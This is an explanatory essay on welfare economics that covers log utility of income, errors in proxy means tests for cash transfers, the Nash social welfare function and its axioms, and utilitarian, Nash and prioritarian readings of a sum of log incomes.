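# Nash social welfare and log utility of income: where aid does most good and which prediction errors cost most

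## Dividing a limited budget among people with unequal incomes

Programmes that give cash to poor households rarely have enough money for everyone who is poor, so someone has to decide who gets it. Suppose a government can give 100 dollars each to a fifth of its households and wants to reach the poorest fifth, but has no record of what most families earn. It can send someone to each house for 15 minutes to ask how many people live there, how many rooms they have and whether they own a refrigerator. It can then estimate each family's income from the answers, though some estimates will be wrong.

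Real programmes look much like this. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 programme in which the charity GiveDirectly, working with the government of Bangladesh, paid about 300 dollars to each of 22,000 households in the south of the country. The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21 percent. Indonesia has several times paid poor households about 100 dollars over a year to soften the effect of fuel price rises.

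To judge how bad a wrong guess is, or to choose between two ways of guessing, the planner has to compare one family's gain with another's. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks outcomes for a whole society, has a standard way to do this.

### Utility, social welfare and one formula

Utility is a number that represents how well off a person is. Economists usually assume that it rises with income, but ever more slowly. An extra $100 may determine whether a family living on $500 a year eats enough, but a family living on $50,000 will hardly notice it. The extra utility from one more dollar is called marginal utility, and its decline as income rises is called diminishing marginal utility.

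A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number so that the planner can rank outcomes. The utilitarian rule adds the utilities. The minimum rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the utility of the worst-off person. Nash social welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. These rules can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy leaves two people with utilities of 2 and 10, and another leaves them with 4 and 7. The first is better by the sum (12 against 11), but the second is better by the minimum (4 against 2) and by the product (28 against 20).

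None of this yields an answer in dollars until the planner says how utility depends on income. The usual choice is a family of curves with a single adjustable number, ρ (the Greek letter rho):

u(y) = y^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or u(y) = ln y when ρ = 1

Here y is a person's income. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of the curve, 1/y^ρ. At ρ = 1 the first expression would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm replaces it, because its slope is 1/y, which matches 1/y^ρ when ρ = 1. For ρ above 1 the formula gives negative numbers, which is fine because only comparisons matter and a less negative number is better.

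The elasticity ρ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If one household lives on 500 dollars a year and another on 5,000, an extra dollar is worth the same to both at ρ = 0, but ten times as much to the poorer household at ρ = 1, a hundred times at ρ = 2 and a thousand times at ρ = 3. These ratios are welfare weights. A person's welfare weight is the social value of giving them one more dollar, relative to giving it to a reference person. When the planner adds up utilities of this kind, the weight equals the ratio of the reference person's income to that person's income, raised to the power ρ.

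A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so equal percentage gains in income count equally. Doubling an income adds about 0.69 to its natural logarithm, whether the income goes from 500 to 1,000 dollars or from 50,000 to 100,000. A gift of 100 dollars raises the logarithm of a 500-dollar income by 0.182 and that of a 5,000-dollar income by 0.020. The poorer household's gain is about nine times as large, rather than ten times like the ratio of the incomes, because each dollar makes that household less poor and the next dollar slightly less valuable.

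Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, use this formula to compare cash programmes in Indonesia and Peru. They add each household's transfer to its income, compute its utility and sum over all households, including those that receive nothing. They set ρ at 3 and also try 1 and 5. The choice of ρ depends on evidence and ethics, but it would not matter much if the planner knew everyone's income and could pay any amount to anyone. For every ρ above zero, the best plan would then be to raise the poorest person to the level of the second poorest, then both to the level of the third, and so on until the money ran out. This ignores delivery costs and any effect of the money on how much people work. The minimum rule leads to the same plan. The size of ρ starts to matter when the payments must all be equal or the planner has to guess people's incomes.

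### Guessing who is poor

Planners in poor countries usually have to estimate people's incomes. Rich countries can check income through the tax system, but Hanna and Olken cite estimates that 87.5 percent of employed people in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru earn too little to pay income tax, so the state has no tax record of their earnings. People asked directly have a reason to lie. Governments have therefore turned to proxy means tests, which predict a household's income or consumption from easily observed traits. The set of traits is usually small and may include the size of the household and the gender of its head (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle 2017). At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues 2026).

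Building a proxy means test requires two datasets. The first is a research survey that records families' assets and their actual consumption. Families have little reason to hide anything in it, because no benefit depends on their answers. Statisticians use the survey to fit a regression that predicts consumption from assets. The second dataset is a door-to-door census that records only assets. The government applies the regression's coefficients to the census to predict each household's consumption, then pays the households whose predicted consumption falls below a cutoff. Most developing countries pay every eligible household the same amount, because officials know that the estimates are rough and a flat payment is easier to explain.

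Hanna and Olken used regressions to predict consumption, with 82 variables in Indonesia and 72 in Peru. The predictions explained between 53 and 66 percent of the variation in consumption. The unexplained variation leads to exclusion errors, which leave out people the programme was meant to reach, and inclusion errors, which give aid to people it was not meant to reach.

Both errors can be stated as rates. Writers broadly agree that the exclusion rate is the share of intended recipients who get nothing, but they define the inclusion rate differently. Hanna and Olken divide the number of people wrongly paid by the number who should not have been paid. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book by Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), divides it by the number who were paid. If four people in ten are poor and the government pays all ten, the inclusion rate is 100 percent on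 the first definition and 60 percent on the second. The table below uses the second definition.

If the government raises the cutoff, it excludes fewer poor households but pays more that aren't poor. Hanna and Olken found that reaching 80 percent of the intended households in Indonesia and Peru meant also paying between 22 and 31 percent of the others. In *A poor means test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) found that standard tests in nine African countries helped to screen out the non-poor but missed many poor people.

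When the number of payments equals the number of intended recipients, as in the Bangladeshi programme, each poor household that the model misses frees a payment for a less poor one, so the two errors are equal in number. Aiken and colleagues compared the predictions with detailed consumption surveys of about 5,000 households. A proxy means test with 45 traits correctly identified 52 percent of the poorest 21 percent, and a scorecard with only ten questions identified 42 percent. A lottery would have identified 21 percent. Aiken and colleagues regard the 45-trait test as close to the best case, since many governments build theirs with less care.

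### What a count of errors misses

The 52 percent figure doesn't measure how poor the missed households were. They may have been just under the line or the poorest in the district.

Grosh and colleagues give an example of ten people with incomes of 6, 8, 11, 15, 21, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 100 dollars. The poverty line is 20 dollars, so the first four are poor. The government has 30 dollars, which is too little to lift all four over the line, and decides to aim at the poorest two. The first four rows below are Grosh and colleagues' scenarios with their error rates. The fifth row, in which the money goes to the two richest people, and the last column are additions. The last column applies the formula above with ρ = 1 to show how much each plan raises the sum of the logarithms of all ten incomes.

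| Who gets the money | Payment each | Exclusion / inclusion error, $20 poverty line | Exclusion / inclusion error, poorest two | Gain in sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes 6 and 8 | $15 | 50% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2.31 |
| Incomes 8 and 11 | $15 | 50% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 1.92 |
| Incomes 11 and 15 | $15 | 50% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 1.55 |
| Everyone | $3 | 0% / 60% | 0% / 80% | 1.65 |
| Incomes 50 and 100 | $15 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.40 |

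Measured against the poverty line, the first three plans have identical error rates, although the first reaches the two poorest people and the third misses both. Grosh and colleagues use this to argue for measuring errors against the group that the programme aims at. The fourth column does this, and there the three plans' error rates differ. But paying the people on 11 and 15 dollars scores 100 percent on both errors, the worst possible, and so does paying the two richest people. Under log utility, paying the people on 11 and 15 dollars does almost four times as much good as paying the two richest.

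Paying everyone 3 dollars has an inclusion error of 60 percent against the poverty line, while giving 15 dollars each to the two people with incomes of 11 and 15 dollars has none. Yet paying everyone does slightly better under log utility. The gap is larger under the minimum rule, because the lowest income rises to 9 dollars if everyone is paid and stays at 6 under the other plan. If a dollar counted the same for everybody (ρ = 0), all five plans would be equally good, since each hands out 30 dollars.

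Specialists in targeting know that some errors matter more than others. Grosh and colleagues write that leaving out an extremely poor person should weigh more than leaving out someone just below the line, and that paying someone just above the line is more acceptable than paying someone rich. Aiken and colleagues likewise write that, of two methods with similar error rates, the better one makes its mistakes closer to the cutoff. Hanna and Olken add that a transfer to a household above the line still has some value, so it is not pure waste. But *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* notes that, with a fixed budget, each non-poor person on the list uses up money that could have gone to a poor one. Weighing these effects against each other requires a social welfare function. A planner who only counts errors has in effect adopted one that gives the same value to every poor person reached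 and no value to anyone else.

The choice of objective can change how a budget should be split between surveys and payments. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a programme in Ethiopia with survey data on 4,694 households. A transfer is worth 100 dollars, about 8 percent of an average household's yearly consumption, and a short poverty survey costs 13 dollars per household (both sums are adjusted for local prices). The planner starts with survey data on 20 percent of households and enough money to pay 5 percent, and can spend on surveying or paying more households. When the aim is to maximize the number of poor households reached, the starting mix is already efficient, and surveys and payments should grow together as the budget grows. When the aim is to maximize the sum of utilities with ρ = 3, the planner does better at the same cost by surveying more households and paying fewer, and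 much of an initial budget should go into surveys.

This is because a survey helps to tell the very poor from the merely poor, and a headcount does not measure that benefit. The simulation covers one country and one set of costs, so its mix of surveys and payments will not carry over to other programmes. The dependence on the objective is harder to dismiss, because both runs used the same data and prices. A planner who accepts that some mistakes are worse than others therefore still has to work out which ones, and by how much.

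## The Nash social welfare function

Nash social welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, gives a planner one way to weigh such mistakes. If there are n people and person i has utility uᵢ, then

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

The definition assumes that every utility is above zero. The geometric mean, W^(1/n), and the sum of logarithms, ln W = ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₙ, rank outcomes in the same order as W, because the nth root and the logarithm both rise whenever W rises. The geometric mean is in the units of a single person's utility.

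Suppose a planner must choose one of three policies for two people, Ana and Ben. The upper half of the table shows their utilities under each policy. In the lower half, Ana's utilities are ten times as large and Ben's are unchanged.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | **10** | 100 | 10.0 | 4.61 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 | **128** | **11.3** | **4.85** |
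| C | 2 | 30 | **32** | 2 | 60 | 7.7 | 4.09 |
| A, Ana × 10 | 100 | 10 | **110** | 10 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 6.91 |
| B, Ana × 10 | 80 | 16 | 96 | 16 | **1,280** | **35.8** | **7.15** |
| C, Ana × 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | **20** | 600 | 24.5 | 6.40 |

At first, a planner who adds utilities chooses A planner's option C, one who looks only at the worse-off person chooses A, and one who multiplies utilities chooses B. After Ana's numbers change, the planner who adds switches to A and the one who looks only at the worse-off person switches to C. The planner who multiplies still chooses B.

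Whether the choice should stay the same depends on what the tenfold change means. If it is only a change of units, like measuring Ana's height in millimetres instead of centimetres, it shouldn't affect the choice. The product rule comes from a problem in which the units were arbitrary.

### From a bargain to a rule for a society

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what deal two rational people should expect to reach when both can gain by cooperating, as an employer and a labour union can. He was not trying to rank outcomes for a society. He inferred each person's utility from their choices among gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting one prize for sure and a coin toss between two others, the first prize's utility is halfway between the utilities of the other two. These choices don't determine the scale or starting point of utility: if the numbers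 u describe a person's choices, so do the numbers au + b for any positive a and any b. Nash fixed the starting point by setting each person's utility to zero if they fail to cooperate, but left the scale free.

He then required three things of the solution. No other available deal can be better for both people. If they would choose a deal when many are available, they must still choose it when some of the others are removed. If the situation is symmetric, so that swapping the two people's utilities gives the same set of possibilities, both must get the same utility.

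These conditions leave only the deal with the largest product of utilities. Nash's proof starts with that deal and chooses each person's units so that it gives both of them a utility of 1. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could agree on a gamble with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the (1, 1) deal, and its product would be slightly above the maximum of 1. So all the available deals fit inside a symmetric square with one edge along the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every deal in the square were available, symmetry and the ban on waste would make (1, 1) the solution. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the condition about disappearing deals, (1, 1) is the solution there too.

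Nash illustrated this with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap possessions but have no money. In the solution, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

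Economists have long criticized the condition that removing unchosen deals must not change the solution. Kensei Nakamura (2025) explains in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* that losing some options can weaken one person's bargaining position, but the condition prevents the solution from reflecting this. A rival solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, therefore compares what each person gets with the most that person could have got. This criticism is about bargaining power, so it doesn't apply directly to a planner who ranks outcomes for other people rather than bargaining with them.

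Kenjiro Nakamura and Mamoru Kaneko made the move from bargaining to planning. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume that there is an outcome, which they call the origin, that is one of the worst states for everyone in the society. They list several criteria that a reasonable social welfare function should satisfy and prove that only one function satisfies them all. It multiplies everyone's gains over the origin:

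W(x) = [u₁(x) − u₁(origin)] × … × [uₙ(x) − uₙ(origin)]

The function uses an origin to avoid an older impossibility result. Kenneth Arrow had shown that a planner who knows only how each person orders the outcomes cannot rank them for society without breaking at least one of a few modest conditions, such as that no single person dictates the ranking. Amartya Sen and others found that utilities do not help if each person's numbers have their own scale and their own zero. Suppose Ana prefers outcome x to outcome y. The planner can always stretch and shift her numbers so that x gets 1 and y gets 0. The numbers then show only that she prefers x, which Arrow's planner already knew.

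Fixing a third outcome, the origin, preserves more information when a person's utilities are rescaled. Suppose Ana's utility is 20 at the origin, 28 at x and 24 at y. Her gain over the origin is twice as large at x as at y. If someone doubles her numbers and adds 5, they become 45, 61 and 53, and the gain at x is still twice the gain at y. Each person has such a ratio, and the Nash function ranks x above y when the product of these ratios is greater than 1.

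Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, state the conditions for a closely related theorem:

- If everyone is better off in x than in y, society must rank x above y.
- The ranking of x and y may depend only on people's utilities at x, at y and at a fixed benchmark outcome, which plays the part of the origin.
- Changing the scale or the zero of any one person's utilities must not change the ranking.

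Together these assumptions require ranking outcomes by the product of people's gains over the benchmark, each raised to some positive power. If the ranking must also stay the same when people swap places, the powers are all equal and the result is the Nash function. Other assumptions about what planners can compare lead to other rules. If they can compare the size of gains across people but not levels of utility, the rule is a sum, possibly weighted. If they can compare levels but not gains, a mild extra condition about equity leads to ranking by the lowest utility.

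The planner's information therefore limits the choice of rule. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) gives the practical example of households that both produce and use electricity. To compare their utilities fully, the planner would need a detailed estimate of what energy is worth to each customer, which is hard to get.

### Why the units drop out

The units of each person's utility do not matter. If we multiply person i's utilities in every outcome by a positive constant cᵢ, the product for outcome x becomes (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ) × W(x). The factor is the same for every outcome, so the ranking does not change. The sum of logarithms rises by the same amount for every outcome. In the table, the factor is 10, so every sum of logarithms in the lower half is 2.30 higher than in the upper half.

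Moulin notes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that no other collective utility function has this property. Suppose a rule for two people treats them alike, so that it ranks the utilities (2, ½) and (½, 2) level, and suppose it ranks (1, 1) above both. Halving all of Ana's utilities and doubling all of Ben's turns (1, 1) into (½, 2) and (2, ½) into (1, 1). If rescaling doesn't change the ranking, the rule must now rank (½, 2) above (1, 1), which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that (1, 1) ranks below both leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the rule must rank all three level. The same steps work for any two outcomes with equal products. If the rule also favours an outcome in which someone gains and nobody loses, it must rank all outcomes by their products.

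Moulin derives the product in a second way. He requires that a rule's ranking of two outcomes not depend on anyone whose utility is the same in both, or on a unit common to everyone, and that a transfer of utility that narrows the gap between two people never count as a loss. The continuous rules that meet these conditions form a family with one adjustable number, ρ. Their formula has the same form as the one for the utility of income, with each person's utility in place of income. At ρ = 0 the rule is the sum of utilities, at ρ = 1 it is the sum of their logarithms, and as ρ grows without limit it approaches a rule that puts the worst-off person first. Only ρ = 1 also makes the ranking independent of each person's own units.

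### One percent against one percent

A small change in Ana's utility changes its logarithm by the size of the change divided by her utility, which is her percentage gain or loss. A small policy change therefore changes ln W by the sum of everyone's percentage gains and losses. At the best outcome, no available small change makes this sum positive. If utility can be shifted smoothly between Ana and Ben in either direction, then at that outcome a small shift raises one's utility by the same percentage that it lowers the other's.

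Equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel when they are large. If Ana loses half her utility, Ben's must double to keep the product the same. A 50 percent gain would leave the product at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its original value.

The percentage rule also gives a test for whether an outcome u is the best one. Suppose the planner can mix outcomes, for example by following one policy in some years and another in the rest, so that each person's utility is the weighted average. If u has the largest product, then for every other available outcome v

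(v₁ − u₁)/u₁ + (v₂ − u₂)/u₂ + … + (vₙ − uₙ)/uₙ ≤ 0

If this sum were positive for some v, mixing a little of v into u would raise ln W, so u would not maximize W. Conversely, if the sum is zero or less, the ratios vᵢ/uᵢ average at most 1. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their average, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1, and v cannot have a larger product than u.

Researchers on computer networks call an outcome that passes this test proportionally fair (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019, *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*). Nash's proof contains the same inequality for two people. When utilities are scaled so that the best deal is (1, 1), the inequality means that no deal's utilities add up to more than 2.

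Policy B has the largest product of the three, but it fails the test because moving to C lowers Ana's utility by 75 percent and raises Ben's by 87.5 percent, a positive sum. If the planner can mix policies, the best plan uses C about a tenth of the time and B otherwise. Ana's utility is then 7.4 and Ben's is 17.3, with a product of 128.8. Switching from this mix to C would lower Ana's utility by 73 percent and raise Ben's by 73 percent, so the changes sum to zero.

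Moulin uses the same trade-off to divide the hours of a shared radio. Suppose six of ten people in an office like only the news station, three like only jazz and one likes only opera, and each person's utility is the share of the day their station plays. Maximizing the sum of utilities means playing news all day, and maximizing the lowest utility gives each station a third of the day. Maximizing the product gives the stations 60, 30 and 10 percent, in proportion to their listeners. At that split, if one percentage point of the day moves from news to jazz, six people each lose one-sixtieth of their listening time and three each gain one-thirtieth, so the total proportional loss equals the total proportional gain.

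This division doesn't depend on how much each person enjoys their station, because that only multiplies their utility by a constant. So nobody can get more airtime by exaggerating. If the manager maximized the sum of utilities instead, people could get more airtime by overstating their enjoyment, and if the manager maximized the minimum utility, they could get more by understating it.

Some goods, such as furniture in an inheritance, cannot be split. Caragiannis and colleagues studied the case where each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items. They proved that under the allocation with the largest product of values, nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, and that if one person envies another's share, removing some single item from that share would end the envy. The fair-division website Spliddit adopted this rule in 2016. A user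 had complained that when three people divided five equally valued items, the old method gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. Dividing the items two, two and one raises the product from 3 to 4.

Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, studied rules that maximize a continuous function that rises with each person's utility. They proved that no other rule of this kind can provide even the looser guarantee that any envy would vanish if some fixed number of items were removed from the envied share. Their proof chains together many tiny trades in which one person's utility rises by the same percentage as another's falls. It shows that any function with such a guarantee must stay the same when one person's utility doubles and another's halves, so it can depend only on the product of utilities.

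### Where to put zero

Changing the units of anyone's utility does not affect how the product ranks policies, but changing the zero point can. If we add 10 to Ana's utility under each of the three original policies, the products become 200 for A, 288 for B and 360 for C, so the planner who multiplies switches from B to C. The planner who adds still chooses C, because every sum rises by 10. Moulin points out that the sum is the only collective utility function that does not depend on individual zeros, just as the product is the only one that does not depend on individual scales.

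He illustrates the problem with a town along a single street, where planners must place something everyone wants nearby, such as a swimming pool. Each resident's utility falls with their distance from it. Suppose one resident lives at the end of a one-mile street and another at its midpoint. If utility reaches zero at a distance of one mile for both, the product of their utilities is largest with the pool a quarter of a mile from the first resident. If each resident's utility instead reaches zero at the point on the street farthest from their home, that point is only half a mile away for the resident in the middle. The best site then moves to that resident's door, even though the town and both residents' preferences between sites are the same.

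Defenders of the rule reply that the problem often has a natural zero. For Nash it was the outcome without a deal, and for Nakamura and Kaneko it was a state among the worst for everyone. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, use the rule to decide who may drive in a highway's fast lanes, and suggest that zero could be the situation with no fast lanes. They argue that such a benchmark lets a planner make trade-offs between people without comparing their utilities, because the planner compares each person only with that person's own benchmark.

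A planner can often defend more than one choice of zero for utility, such as the situation without a policy or the worst possible state, and the choice reflects whether the planner thinks existing inequality matters. For example, a planner might have 100 dollars to divide between two people living on 500 and 5,000 dollars. If utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution gives each of them 50 dollars when zero is their income without the aid, but gives all 100 to the poorer person when zero is no income.

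The rule also cannot rank outcomes when every available outcome leaves someone with zero utility, because all the products are then zero. Caragiannis and colleagues first find the largest group of people who can all have positive utility, then maximize the product within that group, and everyone else gets nothing. Leaving people with nothing is tolerable when dividing an inheritance but much less so when allocating food or medicine. The same difficulty arises with households that have almost no income.

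### A medicine that helps one person more

Suppose a single dose of a medicine would do Ana ten times as much good as it would do Ben. Each person's utility is 0 without the dose, and a planner chooses the probability p that Ana gets it. Her expected utility is 10p and Ben's is 1 − p. The Nash product, 10p(1 − p), is largest at p = ½, so the planner tosses a coin. The planner would also toss a coin if the medicine did Ana a thousand times as much good as it did Ben, because the factor doesn't change which p is best.

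Elokda and colleagues favour the Nash function but accept that in many one-off decisions it disregards differences between people and allocates resources at random. They suspect that this is partly why it has had less attention than the sum or the minimum. Nakamura (2025) also notes that independence from individual scales becomes questionable when the task is to apply a given welfare function rather than to solve a bargaining problem.

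The result depends on where zero utility is set. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a utility of 10 without the medicine, and a single dose would raise Ana to 20 or Ben to 11. The product of their utilities is 200 if Ana gets the dose and 110 if Ben does, so the rule gives it to Ana. The rule responds to different gains when people start from the same level above zero. It ignores only differences that multiply a person's utility by the same factor in every outcome.

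Repeated decisions weaken the objection further. On the highway, some drivers are in a hurry most days and others only occasionally. A planner who maximizes the product of long-run average utilities can give priority to a driver on the few days that driver is in a hurry, because those days matter a lot compared with the driver's other days. The planner can do this without deciding whose hurry is worse.

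Neither reply helps when the planner knows that the difference in benefit is real and has only one decision to make. Moulin's radio example shows that the choice of rule depends on what utility stands for. If the stations are sinking boats, the listeners are passengers and a rescuer has time to reach only one boat, maximizing the product means holding a lottery in which a boat with six people has a 60 percent chance of rescue and a boat with one person has a 10 percent chance. Moulin thinks that nobody would hesitate to save the fullest boat, which maximizes the sum. If the stations instead carry news from home to people from different towns, he prefers to give every town equal time, which maximizes the minimum. He finds the product most convincing for tastes, where nobody can measure intensity and everyone has a reason to exaggerate it. Medical benefit is easier to measure, and a planner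 who can measure it has little reason to ignore the measurement.

### An ethical choice without comparing units

The product rule doesn't require a judgement about whether one unit of Ana's utility is worth one unit of Ben's, but the theorem that Shilov and colleagues state shows that it does require one about how much weight each person gets. If we give Ben's utility a power of 3 and Ana's a power of 1, the three original policies score 10,000, 32,768 and 54,000, so C is now best. This weighted product is just as independent of units as the ordinary one. The equal powers come from the separate requirement that it must not matter who is who. Elokda and colleagues allow unequal powers where there is a reason for them, such as giving emergency workers more weight than other drivers.

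Jacob Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that refusing to compare units is a choice rather than a consequence of limits on measurement. If all of Ana's utility numbers are ten times higher, she may really be ten times better off, or someone may have switched to a smaller unit. A rule that works only with the numbers has to treat these cases alike, and Nebel thinks it far from obvious that a planner should. Someone may also believe that comparisons between people are possible and still adopt a rule that makes them morally irrelevant. On his account, independence from units is a claim about which real differences should count. Nebel grants that, other things being equal, a theory that satisfies the principle behind it is preferable, but thinks one can reasonably reject that principle.

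Caragiannis and colleagues describe the Nash product as a sweet spot between the sum and the minimum, and Moulin calls it a sensible compromise between them. Elokda and colleagues object that balancing fairness against efficiency assumes that the planner can compare people's utilities, and they say that the Nash function encodes both at once. They are right that its ranking uses no common unit, but it still treats a one percent gain in Ana's utility, measured from her zero, as equal in value to a one percent gain in Ben's, measured from his. In Nash's bargaining problem, this equal weighting followed from an assumption that the two people bargain equally well. A planner choosing for others has to defend it as a view about what they are owed.

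## Three ethical readings of a sum of log incomes

A planner who scores an outcome by adding the logarithms of people's incomes gives an extra dollar a weight of 1/y, where y is the recipient's income. If one person lives on 600 dollars a year and another on 3,000, an extra dollar counts five times as much when it goes to the poorer person.

At least three ethical positions lead to this formula. People who hold them can agree that a dollar counts five times as much when it goes to the poorer person, but disagree about why. The dollar may do the poorer person more good, or the same good may matter more when a poor person gets it.

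### How each position arrives at the logarithm

A planner who follows Nash treats income as utility, so maximizing the product of utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of log incomes. The planner must set utility to zero at zero income and give everyone's utility the same exponent in the product, but makes no claim about how much a dollar adds to anyone's wellbeing. The weight 1/y follows from the moral judgement that a small percentage gain for one person offsets an equal percentage loss for another.

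A utilitarian planner adds up wellbeing, counting each unit equally, whoever gets it. To arrive at a sum of log incomes, this planner needs the factual premise that each person's wellbeing is a + b ln y, with the same b for everyone. The constant a can differ between people, because each person's a adds the same amount to the total in every outcome. The weight 1/y is then a factual claim about how much a dollar adds to wellbeing, and evidence could show it to be wrong.

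A third planner thinks that wellbeing rises in step with income, so a dollar does everyone the same amount of good, but that this good matters more the worse off the recipient is. This is the priority view applied to income, and 1/y is again a moral judgement. Anthony Atkinson used the same kind of function in 1970 to measure inequality, with ρ standing for how much society dislikes it. He asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. At ρ = 1 the answer is the geometric mean. For incomes of 600 and 3,000 dollars, the geometric mean is 1,342 and the average is 1,800, so the planner would give up about a quarter of total income to have the rest divided equally.

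A sum of log incomes can also rest on a mixture of fact and judgement. Suppose wellbeing is the square root of income. A dollar then adds 2.24 times as much wellbeing at an income of 600 dollars as at 3,000. If the planner maximises the product of people's wellbeing, each unit of wellbeing also counts 2.24 times as much for the poorer person, so the dollar counts five times as much in total. The ratio is five for any positive power of income, because ln(yᵃ) = a ln y. If researchers established that wellbeing follows the square root, the utilitarian would have to cut the ratio from 5 to 2.24, but the planner who multiplies would change nothing.

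### Utility-weights and equity-weights

Government economists face the same question in benefit-cost analysis, which adds up what people would pay for a policy's gains and what they would accept for its losses. *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023) gives the example of a policy that benefits a corporate attorney by 100 dollars and costs a custodial worker 90. The standard method counts this as a net gain of 10 dollars. If the attorney earns four times as much as the custodian, log weights make the custodian's loss equivalent to 360 of the attorney's dollars.

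Acland and Greenberg separate two reasons for such weights. Utility-weights correct for the diminishing marginal utility of income. Equity-weights are an extra multiplier on wellbeing itself, for people who care more about gains to the poor even after that correction. They think analysts should set utility-weights, because people's behaviour reveals how they value money. They think nobody should build equity-weights into the analysis, because how to trade total wellbeing against its distribution is a moral question for officials who answer to voters.

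Acland and Greenberg also object that an equity-weighted total hides what a policy does. Suppose that, after utility-weighting, the wealthy gain 100 and the poor lose 25 under one policy, while the wealthy lose 100 and the poor gain 75 under another. With an equity-weight of 2 on the poor, both policies score 50, although the first raises total wellbeing and widens the gap, while the second lowers total wellbeing and narrows the gap. They would rather report the equity-weight at which each policy breaks even, which is 4 for the first and 1.33 for the second. An official then only has to decide whether the weight they would give the poor is above or below that number.

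Under this scheme, the factor of five is a utility-weight if wellbeing is the logarithm of income, and an equity-weight if wellbeing is proportional to income. An analyst who uses a sum of log incomes in a benefit-cost study is therefore measuring wellbeing in the first case, but making a policy choice about its distribution in the second.

The division of labour is less clean than Acland and Greenberg suggest. People who would pay the same amount for something can get different amounts of wellbeing from it, and Acland and Greenberg assume that the mix of people who get much and people who get little is the same in rich and poor groups. They accept that nobody can test this directly. John Broome, an economist and philosopher, goes further in the London Review of Books' *On Ethics and Economics*. He doubts that one can usefully separate the size of a person's gain from how much it should count,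 and thinks comparing different people's good is a question of both fact and value. If he is right, no analyst can set utility-weights without making a value judgement. Even so, it's useful to know which assumptions a survey could overturn. Acland and Greenberg also admit they have no defence against someone who thinks social welfare is a single value and sees no reason to report its parts separately.

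### The priority view

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the priority view in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent must choose between moving to a city, where a seriously ill child can get treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy child would have a better life. Parfit gave the healthy child a wellbeing of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Total wellbeing is higher in the suburb, at 34 compared with 30. Parfit suggested that moving to the city could still be right, because benefits to people matter more the worse off those people are.

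The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), by Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, defines the priority view as ranking outcomes by the sum of g(w), where w is each person's wellbeing and g is a function that always rises, but ever more slowly. The logarithm is one such function, but in Parfit's example it is too mild to change the choice, since the product of wellbeing is 200 for the city and 225 for the suburb. In the family of curves with an adjustable ρ, applied here to wellbeing, the city wins only when ρ is above about 1.9. Someone can therefore accept the priority view without accepting the logarithm.

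Parfit compared the priority view to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a person's priority depends on how badly off they are, not on how they compare with others. An egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, can reach the same ranking by subtracting a suitable penalty for inequality from total wellbeing.

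Adler, a legal scholar, defends the view by asking what claim each person has when a planner compares two outcomes. Someone who would be better off in one outcome has a claim in its favour. Suppose a policy would move five units of wellbeing from Iris to Juan, who is worse off, and still leave her at least as well off as him. Their claims involve the same amount of wellbeing. If a person's level of wellbeing affects the strength of a claim at all, Juan's claim must be stronger, so the transfer is an improvement, whereas a utilitarian would be indifferent to it.

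Combining this transfer principle with two others leads to the priority view. One is that people unaffected by a choice should not influence the ranking. Otherwise, how well off the ancient Egyptians were could change what we ought to do for people alive now. The other is continuity, which says that tiny changes in wellbeing should not reverse a clear preference. Giving absolute priority to the worst off violates continuity. That rule would use a pill to stop one very ill person's headaches from getting slightly worse rather than cure thousands of people who are almost as ill. Any impartial ranking based only on wellbeing must have the priority form if it satisfies all three principles and counts a gain for someone as an improvement when nobody loses.

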